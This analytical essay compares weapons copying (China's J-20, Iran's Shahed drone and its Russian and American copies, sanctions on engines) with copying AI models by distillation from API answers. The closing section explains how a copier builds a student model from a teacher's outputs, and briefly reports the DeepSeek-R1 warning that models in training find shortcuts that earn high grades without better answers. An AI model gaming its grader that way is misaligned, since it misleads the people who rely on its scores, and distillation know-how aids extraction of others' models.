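In The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019), Farley wrote that, if the brothers were right, the advantage of developing a weapon first might be growing, although most scholars thought it was shrinking. In a second column for The Diplomat, he raised several objections, including that Dreadnought combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship first but built theirs more slowly. Precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing technologies, would be a closer modern equivalent, and China seemed to have mastered those better than stealth.

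The brothers replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time and that several of its components were new, including turbines, which had reached warships only in the late 1890s. They added that the F-22 could also count as a rearrangement, because it improved on stealth, engines and sensors that the United States already had. China started without those technologies, whereas Germany had some of the best steel and chemical industries in the world. This may partly explain the difference in how fast the two countries copied.

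Japan is a better comparison because it attempted both kinds of copying. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-built warships, and by 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in advanced electronics and had worked with American arms companies for decades. Yet the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16 was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much. Gilli and Gilli mention this only briefly, but it supports their argument more strongly than the Chinese case does, because Japan's trouble can't be blamed on a backward economy.

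*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in International Security, the journal that had published the article. Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars Gilli and Gilli had criticised, had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that weapons could become easier to "loot" as they shared more technology with civilian products. The brothers accept that such components are sold around the world, but deny that buying them gives a state the experience to combine them into a competitive fighter.

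Farley also pointed out that the article left out export controls and patents, which might have slowed China as much as complexity did, and the legal arms trade, which might spread technology better than hacking. Lewis testified that the arms embargo imposed on China after 1989 had become less of an obstacle, because it did not cover advanced commercial technology that could help military production. He also called foreign investment China's largest source of technology. Western aircraft companies with factories there had taught Chinese workers about machining tolerances, weld quality and careful assembly. This tacit knowledge passed through personal contact, as Gilli and Gilli's theory would predict.

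Lewis considered espionage more useful than the brothers did. He argued that stolen databases record how a weapon's design changed, how its makers solved production problems and what the tests found, so they contain some of the experience that a finished blueprint omits. He judged that China would probably have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter without them. Mauro Gilli answered a similar point in his interview with Gady by saying that stolen files may be out of date or incomprehensible, and may not explain how to combine the parts. The two positions are compatible, because files that a beginner can't use may still save an experienced engineer months of testing.

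### When a weaker copy is good enough

A copier does not always need an equal weapon. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, described China as trying to blunt American technological superiority while it worked towards parity. Gady suggested that a long-range anti-ship missile costs up to a little over $1 million, while the aircraft carrier it threatens costs over $13 billion. Another example is China's H-6 bomber, which comes from a 1950s Soviet design. According to NDU Press (2025), the current versions have better engines and mainly carry long-range missiles. Because they can launch these missiles from a distance, China has less need for a stealthy bomber.

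Buyers may also accept inferior weapons. Lewis noted that most Chinese arms were not as good as the best Western ones but were good enough for many customers and much cheaper. In *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends*, a 2020 study for the British defence institute RUSI, Bronk expected China's developments of the Su-27 family, a Russian design it had copied, to help it overtake Russia as the leading source of non-Western combat aircraft from the mid-2020s.

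Gilli and Gilli offer two answers. The first is that China has bought carriers, submarines and stealth fighters, so its leaders evidently do not think missiles are enough. The second is that a slightly inferior weapon can be at a severe disadvantage in some contests. In the second part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, they argue that stealth aircraft have to evade radar that keeps improving, so a minor flaw can get one detected. A force can partly compensate through tactics, as Serbia did in 1999, but they saw little sign that China had designed the J-20 to fight differently from American aircraft. Their answer is convincing for fighters that have to fight the F-22 in the air, but much less so for missiles or exports.

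### Chinese fighters in 2025 and 2026

The engine problem persisted for several years after the article appeared. In October 2023, the Pentagon still listed the WS-15 and the ability to supercruise among the upgrades China was preparing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 24 January 2026, the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of one flying with exhaust nozzles that matched the WS-15's. Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) judged that the engine would narrow the gap with the F-22 without closing it. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026) reported that the aircraft was entering service with an engine estimated to be more powerful than the F-22's but not yet proven reliable. Durability has been a weakness before, and another 19FortyFive article cites a think-tank report that Chinese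 engines may last only a quarter as long as Western ones.

China's production of the J-20 fighter has grown quickly. Bronk (2026) concluded in *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats* that Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance in 2025 than it had in 2020. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported his estimate that China was building more than 120 J-20As a year, over twice the number of F-35s the United States was buying. These numbers show that China can manufacture a complex aircraft in quantity, though not that each J-20 is as good as an American fighter.

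China is also designing aircraft that have no foreign equivalent in service. It began testing two tailless jets in December 2024, and FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon expects them to become operational by 2035. According to CAPSS (2025), an Indian air power research centre, observers did not expect such aircraft so soon because they underestimated China's ability to produce new designs.

This record contradicts one of the brothers' forecasts. Andrea Gilli told Gady in 2019 that current trends would not end the American arms industry's advantage any time soon, but Bronk's assessment seven years later suggests that much of the advantage in the air has gone. Their central argument holds up better. Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it would fail. The J-20 received its intended engine more than 25 years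 after the project began and about 20 years after the F-22 entered service. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributed most of China's military capability to absorbing foreign technology, but noted that advanced technology is hard to copy.

If every Chinese success counted as slow learning, no result could refute the argument that complexity protects advanced weapons. A quick, cheap copy that matched the original would refute it, but the J-20 is not one. Its history fits Lewis's view that a country can succeed if it spends billions for decades and takes whatever technology it can get. By the end, China had acquired much of the know-how as well as the aircraft.

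### Simple weapons and software

If complexity protects weapons from being copied, states with ordinary industries should be able to copy a simple weapon, one with few parts, generous tolerances and components that civilians can buy. Farley made much the same point about cruise and ballistic missiles. He thought their spread depended more on political decisions than on technical difficulty.

Mauro Gilli nevertheless doubted predictions that many states would soon carry out American-style targeted strikes with drones. He told Gady that simple countermeasures limited the drones of the time, that reliable ones were harder to develop than most people acknowledged, and that most countries lacked the communications to use them. A drone that makes a single flight to a fixed point needs far less communications support, so by the Gilli brothers' reasoning it should be much easier to copy.

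Their argument applies only partly to software. They consider software the hardest part of a modern fighter to develop, and they expected artificial intelligence to make weapons more complex and harder to imitate. But anyone who obtains a complete program can copy it exactly, so complexity would only make it harder for them to change the program or write its successor. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would therefore get its full performance, but perhaps not the ability to train the next model. Distillation fits the argument less well, because the copier never has to work out how the original was built.

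## Why have cheap attack drones been copied so easily?

Iran's Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone with a triangular wing, a propeller and a piston engine. It is a simple machine and has spread easily, which fits the complexity argument. Russia bought a licence to build it in 2022 and has since redesigned it. The United States made its own version based on a captured one and used it against Iran in 2026. China showed a similar drone, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024.

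### Where the design came from

The Shahed-136 may itself be a copy. According to *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page by the American think tank CSIS, Iranian engineers made the Shahed-131 by copying Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on enemy radars, and adding satellite navigation. They then enlarged the 131 to make the 136. *The Shahed Story*, an article on the drone industry website UAS Vision, traces the Harpy back through a South African design to a German anti-radar drone that never entered service.

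The case for this ancestry rests largely on the aircraft looking alike, and RUSI's *Russia’s Iranian-Made UAVs* calls the Shahed's origins "quite obscure". In December 2014, an Iranian news agency published a picture of a very similar drone, which had a camera in its nose and could fly for an hour. The drones that struck Saudi oil facilities in September 2019 had flown at least several hundred kilometres, and investigators found no optical sensor in the debris. If either the Harpy or the 2014 drone was the ancestor, Iranian engineers kept the shape and left out the sensor, which made the weapon much simpler but limited it to fixed locations because it could not search for a target.

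The evidence of copying is much stronger for the engine. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces parts from recovered weapons, examined 20 Iranian drones and munitions in Ukraine between November 2022 and March 2023, about half of them Shahed-136s. CNN (2023) reported that the investigators found the markings of an Iranian company, Mado, on the spark plug caps, along with serial numbers in the sequence Mado used. Mado had reverse-engineered the engine from the Limbach L550E, a German engine designed for motor gliders.

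Iran probably obtained as many as 34 of the German engines in 2005 and 2006, through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan that falsified export documents, according to *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, a study by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group. By March 2011 Mado was advertising copies. Yet Iran did not use Shahed-type drones on any scale until 2019. The Wisconsin Project suggests a shortage of engines may explain the delay, because a one-way drone destroys its engine on its first flight, while a reconnaissance drone can reuse its engine many times.

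Chinese suppliers may have ended that shortage. A businessman originally from Xiamen, China, bought the German company Limbach in 2011. A sister company in Xiamen began making Limbach's engines the next year, and a Chinese firm took over Limbach in 2017. A Hong Kong company run by Mado's Chinese partner later spent more than $450,000 on alloy castings and spark plug caps. The Wisconsin Project acknowledges that none of this proves a Limbach company sold anything to Iran. It is also unclear whether Mado could have made thousands of engines without Chinese parts.

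### Licensed production in Russia

Russia received its first Shaheds in August 2022 and renamed the larger type the Geran-2. Iran at first denied supplying them, then said it had sold Russia drones before the war. In late 2022 a Russian delegation travelled to Iran to settle a $1.75 billion deal to produce the drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

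Iran's deal with Russia supplied most of what a copier normally has to work out for itself. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024) reports that Iran agreed to provide about 600 disassembled drones, training, the technology, much of the factory equipment and enough components for almost 1,350 more drones. Russia would then obtain the engines, electronics and warheads for over 4,000 itself. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), workers began by assembling kits, moved on to making airframes, and were eventually to build the drones with little Iranian help. The arrangement resembled the post-war "know-how contracts" of Japanese and South Korean firms.

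The deal worked quickly. In July 2023, about eight months later, investigators from Conflict Armament Research (2023) examined the remains of two Geran-2s and concluded that Russia had begun making its own version. A second factory, at Izhevsk, started production that year and replaced much of the Iranian design. Its engineers used foam instead of honeycomb in the airframe, fitted a Russian satellite receiver and warhead, and reduced the flight controller's circuit board from eight layers to four.

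Russian production still depends heavily on other countries. The Izhevsk drones use Chinese-made engines. According to Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026), China has reportedly supplied the Alabuga plant with components and machine tools, and North Korea has reportedly recruited up to 12,000 workers and engineers for it. With that help, the plant was making as many as 5,500 drones a month by early 2026, FlightGlobal reported.

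Russian engineers have also gone beyond the original. They first put a Chinese jet engine in the Iranian airframe, which raised its top speed to about 480 kilometres an hour, twice that of the Geran-2. The airframe was too weak to manoeuvre at that speed, so they designed two new ones. The Geran-4, introduced in 2026, has a reinforced and more aerodynamic body, and the Geran-5 lacks the original's triangular wing and looks more like a cruise missile. UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* reports that by August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence estimated Russia was making about 3,000 of these jet drones and 2,800 Geran-2s a month. Russia took about four years to go from assembling foreign kits to designing its own airframes, although it still buys the jet engines.

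### The American version

SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed the American copy, LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System). Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had disputed the Gilli brothers' argument, worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and was one of the officials who pushed for the drone.

Horowitz told Altman (2026), in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon*, that the United States first obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in early 2024 and that the proposal for a copy reached him that May. The proposal needed only tens of millions of dollars, but nobody had budgeted for it. He thought the main obstacle was a habit of buying small numbers of the best weapons available. The United States may have obtained the drone earlier, as a defence official told Martinez (2025), in *US sends 1-way attack drones to the Middle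 East*, that this had happened "several years ago".

The Pentagon showed LUCAS in July 2025 and sent a squadron to the Middle East by late November. It confirmed the drone's first use in combat on 28 February 2026, during the opening strikes on Iran (Simkins, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, 2026). That was about 21 months after the proposal reached Horowitz. American commanders spoke openly about the copying. Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America" (The Washington Times, 2026).

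SpektreWorks gave LUCAS several features that the original Shahed lacked. Some of the drones carry a camera and a satellite link, so an operator can redirect them far beyond the horizon. The company says the drones can coordinate an attack among themselves and exchange data over a "mesh" network, in which each drone relays messages for the others. The payload bay can hold either explosives or reconnaissance equipment. The drone can continue to its target alone if an enemy jams its communications. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told The Washington Times that this made it a weapon with some autonomous functions, which she distinguished from an autonomous weapon.

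### How the copies compare

The table draws on the two CSIS publications and a Pentagon fact sheet reported by FlightGlobal. The American drone's payload and weight come from Paul (2026), *Inside LUCAS*.

| | Shahed-136 | Geran-2 | LUCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 200 kg | Similar, more with heavy warheads | About 82 kg |
| Range | Estimates from 1,000 to 2,500 km | Similar with the original load | About 800 km |
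| Payload | 20–50 kg | 50 kg at first, later 90 kg or more | Up to 18 kg |
| Guidance | Satellite and inertial navigation to a fixed point | The same, with stronger protection against jamming and, later, cameras and radio links | Autonomous flight, with a camera and satellite link on some |
| Reported unit cost | $20,000–50,000 | $48,000 planned, later $70,000–80,000 | $10,000–55,000 |

The range of the Shahed-136 is uncertain because Iran's figures are hard to check. RUSI estimated it from the smaller Shahed-131, which probably flies about 900 kilometres. The Shahed-136's wingspan is 13.6 per cent greater. If its fuel tanks are in the wings and are larger by the same proportion in all three dimensions, they hold nearly 50 per cent more fuel, which would give a range of 1,350 to 1,500 kilometres. This calculation does not include the extra fuel that a heavier drone burns per kilometre. The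 US Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate is much higher, at 2,500 kilometres.

Reported prices for the Shahed differ partly because some are what it costs to make and others are what Russia paid. Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K* reports that leaked documents put the first price at over $370,000 each, falling to about $193,000 for bulk orders. TWZ says in *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* that it could not authenticate the leak. Ukrainian intelligence separately told CNN that Russia paid an average of $200,000 per drone in 2022 and that each one cost it about $70,000 by 2025, according to Babaiev's *Russia ramps up drone war with more than 6,000 Shaheds monthly*. If these figures are roughly right, making the drone domestically cut Russia's cost by about two-thirds.

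The figures for LUCAS are easier to reconcile. A US Central Command spokesman told TWZ in December 2025 that each drone cost about $35,000. The Pentagon's fact sheet of March 2026 gives a range of $10,000 to $55,000. DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* gives a price of "$55,000 or less" for what it calls a family of drones. Most likely, $35,000 is a typical price and the cost varies with the payload and electronics.

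An American official called LUCAS an improvement on Iran's Shahed drone. It is better connected, but Chapple's *Return To Sender?* describes it as smaller, slower and less destructive for a similar price. It is still a cheap way to attack distant targets, though its range is shorter than the Shahed's.

### Why copying worked

A copy of the Shahed can differ in size or material with little harm, as long as it still flies straight. SpektreWorks could therefore build a drone less than half as heavy, whereas Tupolev's engineers had to decide how thick each piece of skin could be when copying the B-29. RUSI thought that any amateur handyman could make the Shahed's airframe of carbon-fibre cloth and honeycomb. The engine and electronics come largely from civilian markets. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Experts Discuss Iranian Drone Capabilities* (2026), navigation engineer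 Todd Humphreys said that Iran had assembled the drone from off-the-shelf parts but had given it many of the abilities of American military GPS equipment.

A one-way drone can also be built with poor parts, since it flies only once. Militarnyi's *Russian Shahed Engines Prove Several Times Worse Than Iranian Versions* cites a Ukrainian foundation's finding that Iranian engines run for 20 hours or more, Russian copies for four or five and Chinese ones for up to two. A fighter engine that wore out in five hours would be useless, but at the Shahed's usual speed of about 180 kilometres an hour, five hours is enough to fly 900 kilometres, so the Russian copy can reach most Ukrainian cities. Two hours would cover only 360 kilometres, but the Izhevsk factory relies on Chinese engines for long-range attacks, so the two-hour figure can hardly be true of all of them.

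Because each drone is so cheap, an attacker can also lose most of a salvo and still do damage worth more than the drones cost. Ukraine claimed to have shot down 340 of the first 400 drones that Russia launched, but Russia went on to buy and build thousands more.

The attacks left wrecks for engineers to study, and their findings circulated. Ukraine's armed forces published a technical report on a Shahed-131 that showed where each component sat and how Iran had protected the drone against jamming. Binnie noted in *Ukraine conflict* that the report appeared to be a translation of an American document. A state that wanted to copy the drone could compare many examples to learn which features changed between batches, something a single captured aircraft cannot show.

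### Making thousands of them

The United States had a working copy by the start of the war with Iran, but only a small stock of the drones. In March 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told DefenseScoop that the stock was "in the dozens" and that the military had shipped what it had. Russia was making about 180 a day. The Pentagon announced plans for mass production that month, and it can hire several manufacturers at once because it owns the design.

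Even the airframe becomes harder to make at this scale. In November 2026 the robotics company Machina had a $9 million contract to show that robots in shipping containers could build LUCAS airframes at remote locations, as Altman reported in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (2026). According to UA.News' *Machina receives $9M for containerized LUCAS airframe production*, one production cell would take two to five days per airframe, or six to fifteen a month. The company's founder put the cost of a 12-foot airframe at $15,000 to $40,000, which could exceed the usual price of a complete LUCAS. Machina uses metal because it is cheaper and production is easier to automate. Its half-size prototype was unstable in crosswinds until engineers moved the engine.

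### Jamming and tactics

A drone that navigates by satellite is easy to throw off course because satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer drowns them out, and a spoofer replaces them with false ones. The Shahed has an inertial unit, which estimates the drone's position from its movements, but the error grows the longer the drone flies without a satellite fix.

Russia's best defence against jamming so far is an antenna with several receiving elements. By comparing the signals that reach each element, it can suppress interference from particular directions. Four elements can cancel three jammers and eight can cancel seven, so Ukraine needs more jammers in more places each time the number of elements rises. The Iranian original had four. By January 2025 Gerans were flying with a Chinese antenna that had eight elements in a circle. A sixteen-element antenna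 had appeared by March, and another, with its elements in a square grid, followed about three months later. CSIS interprets each change as a response to better Ukrainian jamming. Even so, a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming still neutralised nearly half the drones in some night attacks.

Other changes began as improvised experiments. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a mobile phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. Analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position over a Ukrainian network, so that Russian planners could locate air defences from where the signal stopped. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version of the device. That summer Russia added mesh radios, and some drones now circle over Ukraine as relays so that operators in Russia can steer others deeper into the country. An engineer who took apart a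 Geran could quickly copy the radio, but would not learn from it how many drones to launch, where to place the relays or which routes avoid anti-aircraft guns.

These changes appear to have had some effect. Ukraine intercepted 94 to 97 per cent of Shahed-type drones between August 2024 and February 2025, but 82 per cent in May and 86 per cent in June, according to figures that Re: Russia (2025) took from a project analysing Ukrainian military data. Russia was also launching many more drones, so it is hard to tell how much the new equipment contributed.

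### How fast Russia and Ukraine copy each other

Russian and Ukrainian forces constantly recover each other's equipment at the front. In 2024 Russian units began flying small attack drones steered through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Ukrainian manufacturers had their own in use within about a year. That interval is approximate because it is measured between the first public sightings, and armies hide what they are testing. Russian firms have also built versions of the heavy multi-rotor drones that Ukraine uses to drop bombs at night.

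The dates on a drone's parts show how quickly it got from factory to battlefield. One Russian Geran drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a satellite receiver installed on 8 October. A year later Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, was still finding gaps of about a week, according to UA.News' *Russia is producing up to 3,000 Shahed drones per month*. Ukrainian manufacturers told the American senator Jeanne Shaheen that they revised their drones every two weeks, which she compared with a six-month schedule in the United States.

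Drone designs change so quickly that a recovered drone soon goes out of date. The United States copied a Shahed it had acquired by early 2024, but by the time the copy, LUCAS, flew in combat, Russia had changed the antennas, radios and warheads of its own version several times. The airframe stayed current for longer, because Russia kept the original shape until 2026.

### The captured RQ-170

Iran has also tried to copy a far more sophisticated drone. In December 2011 it obtained a largely intact American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy, tailless reconnaissance aircraft. It later displayed what it called a copy, along with smaller aircraft of the same shape. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officers said its design was based on the Sentinel.

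That drone had flown in from another country, so Iran had built more than a display model. An aircraft without a tail is naturally unstable, so Iranian engineers must have found a way to control it. However, the evidence does not reveal what was inside, just as it did not for the display model that Gilli and Gilli discussed. Nobody outside Iran has shown that the later aircraft have the original's radar-absorbing materials, sensors or secure communications.

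Iran had one Sentinel to study and could not buy civilian substitutes for the parts it was unable to make. It also gains little from an inferior copy, because a reconnaissance drone that defenders can see on radar has lost its main advantage, whereas an inferior copy of a Shahed still works as a cheap bomb.

### The Houthis and Hezbollah

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, have used Shahed-type drones since at least 2019. They claimed responsibility for the attack on the Saudi oil facilities that year, although the United States believed Iran had organised it. In 2021 the Houthis exhibited the Waid-2, which is the Shahed-136 under another name.

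The Houthis' claims to have designed such weapons deserve suspicion. The UN Security Council banned arms shipments to them in 2015, and RUSI argues that Iran therefore pretends that Houthi drones are Yemeni. Iran rarely showed the same types in its own colours, and it smuggled missiles into Yemen in sections and had them repainted. UN investigators matched engine debris from the 2019 attack to a model sold by Mado, and found another Mado engine in a Houthi drone that struck Tel Aviv in 2024. In June 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized a large Iranian arms shipment that apparently contained complete drones of a smaller Shahed type, according to TWZ's *Russia Now Using Iranian Shahed-107 Drones To Strike Beyond The Front Lines*.

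A workshop in Yemen could probably build the airframe, because this takes little equipment. The recovered engines are good evidence that the Houthis still relied on imports for the engine, which took Iran years to copy. They do not show how many drones the Houthis assembled locally.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and trains, has flown Iranian-designed drones over Israel since 2004. In July 2024 police in Spain and Germany arrested four people suspected of buying drone parts for it. If the suspicion was correct, Hezbollah was assembling some of its drones itself but still depended on foreign engines and electronics. Iran gave both groups something closer to a kit with instructions than the ability to develop the next design on their own.

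### What recovered parts reveal about sanctions

RUSI reported that in late 2022 President Biden set up a task force to find out why 82 per cent of the components in Shaheds shot down over Ukraine came from the United States. Counts like this somewhat exaggerate American involvement, because a cheap voltage converter counts as much as a navigation computer. The parts are also sold freely around the world, often through several dealers, and their makers may not know where they end up. Russia's Lancet-3, a smaller attack drone, contains an AI module from the American company Nvidia and a Swiss navigation receiver, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

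Investigators trace a part by reading its serial number, asking the manufacturer who bought it and following the sales from there. In Ukraine, Conflict Armament Research found that someone had erased serial numbers from Shahed components, which stopped them from identifying the buyers. Even a successful trace can come too late. A UN panel found that parts a Czech company exported to Hong Kong in 2010 had ended up in Iranian missiles used in 2019.

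The engine is the best test of whether sanctions can cut off supply, since every Shahed-136 needs one and few companies make it. The United States sanctioned Limbach's Xiamen branch in October 2024, and the European Union followed in December. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* cites documents obtained by Reuters, which show that the Izhevsk factory planned to build over 6,000 drones in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before. The drones were to use Chinese-made L550E engines. Sanctions may have raised the cost of engines or forced the factory to use more intermediaries, but they did not cut off the supply.

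The Wisconsin Project thinks that governments acted too late and against too few people. Limbach's owner remained free of sanctions, and his group had set up another engine company in Xi'an shortly before the Xiamen branch was penalised. The Project recommends that governments review foreign takeovers of firms that make ordinary parts with military uses, because a new owner can share the firm's know-how with its other factories. Such a review in 2017 might have slowed the spread of the engine, although Mado had by then been advertising its own copy for six years.

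## How can an AI model be copied from its answers?

Distillation is the main way to turn an AI model's answers into a competing model. Google researchers developed its best-known form to compress their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Their method relied on information that a copier usually can't get from an API.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

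Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a student to reproduce the teacher's whole set of probabilities as well as the correct answer. They worked with models that recognised images and speech, which choose between categories instead of tokens. In one of their examples, a model is very unlikely to mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Such differences between wrong answers, which a list of correct answers does not contain, show how the teacher generalises.

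The probability q of option i depends on the logits z and on a setting T, called the temperature:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so unlikely options have more influence on training. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Both models use the same raised temperature during training, which minimises a weighted sum:

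loss = w × T² × H(teacher, student) + (1 − w) × H(correct answer, student)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where p is the target probability and q is the student's. It is large when the student gives a low probability to something with a high target probability. The second term always uses a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature weakens the corrections from the first term, and the factor T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities.

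Suppose that only three tokens are possible and the temperature is 1. The table shows how far the student is from the teacher.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Teacher × ln(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0851 |

The total, about 0.085, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Cross-entropy equals this divergence plus an amount that depends only on the teacher, so reducing one reduces the other. Each training step pushes the logits in proportion to the gaps between the two sets of probabilities, with a strength of 0.2 upward for A and 0.1 downward for each of B and C.

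In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained without its help, made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against choosing 3, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities had indicated which of the other digits looked like a 3.

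### What an API leaves out

An API that returns only the chosen token hides most of this information, including that the teacher rated B twice as likely as C. If the teacher picks A, the student's target becomes 1 for A and 0 for the others. Training now pushes A up with a strength of 0.5, B down with 0.3 and C down with 0.2, as though the teacher had been certain.

A copier could recover some of the missing information by asking the same question repeatedly, if the API picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. About 70 of every 100 replies would begin with A. But with 100 replies, the copier could estimate C's probability of 0.1 only to within about 0.03, and only for one position in one text. Repeating this for every position in many texts would soon become prohibitively expensive.

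Copiers therefore treat the teacher's answers as ordinary training text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this, because APIs do not expose the probabilities that the 2015 method needs. Anyone running an open-weight model can read those probabilities directly.

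### The stages of distilling a language model

The copier first needs prompts that exercise the abilities it wants to copy, and the quality of these prompts matters a great deal. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 ways of producing tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work on a computer. The same small student model was trained on 10,000 examples from each. Its score on a test of command-line work ranged from 0.4 to 10.9 per cent, depending on where the tasks came from.

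The copier then collects the teacher's responses, preferably with the reasoning. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a student on a larger model's responses to 10,000 prompts. The student solved 67.8 per cent of 500 competition mathematics problems when the responses included the reasoning, and 31.4 per cent when they contained only final answers. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning. The student was already a capable model, so part of the drop in mathematics may have come from learning to skip the reasoning.

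The copier then discards wrong answers, duplicates and questions that are too easy. *s1* (2025), which trained a reasoning model on very little data, collected 59,000 examples and kept 1,000. Raoof and colleagues gained about three percentage points by keeping the tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote its longest responses. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples repeats the calculation for A, B and C at every token.

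The teacher can also grade the student's work during reinforcement learning. The student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, so the student learns from the teacher's scores instead of the teacher's answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that this adds much, because such scores are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use on that scale.

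Grading by a model can also fail in a way that more money would not fix. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that a model in training may find shortcuts that earn high grades without giving better answers. They used a grading model's preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

### What transfers to the student

In 2023 several groups claimed that cheap student models had nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim by training students with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts and judged roughly 70 per cent of the student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

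The students did worse on factual tests than the raters' judgments suggested. On Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia, the largest student's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters missed many of the errors. Narrow copying worked better, with the same model scoring 27 after training on about 6,000 questions similar to those in the test.

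Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning on a modest amount of data mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. This explanation has held up better than the claim in the paper's title. The student models learned from ordinary chat and started from models that are weak by today's standards, while later copiers had stronger starting models, reasoning traces and far more data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, over 130 times the largest amount in the 2023 experiments.

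In 2025, DeepSeek provided the best-known counterexample by distilling R1 into open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), the distilled models matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several mathematics and coding tests. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that small models improved more when they were distilled than when they were trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

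The s1 model reasoned well after training on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. It also seemed to improve when researchers made it reason for longer, but *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that had not been distilled from another model. Cutting the reasoning short was enough to produce this pattern, so it is poor evidence of what s1 learned from its teacher model.

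Two sets of experiments from 2026 show that the gains can be uneven. *The Distillation Game* describes training a small Llama model on reasoning traces from the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Raoof and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of agents at work. The table compares both sets of results with the 2023 result.

| Experiment | Test | Before, % | After, % |
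|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, 13 billion weights | Factual questions | 20 | 15 |
| *The Distillation Game*, 3 billion weights | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.8 | 52–55 |
| *The Distillation Game*, 3 billion weights | Harder mathematics (MATH) | 1.0 | 12–16 |
| Raoof and colleagues, 32 billion weights | Average of seven agent tests | 22.8 | 44.8 |
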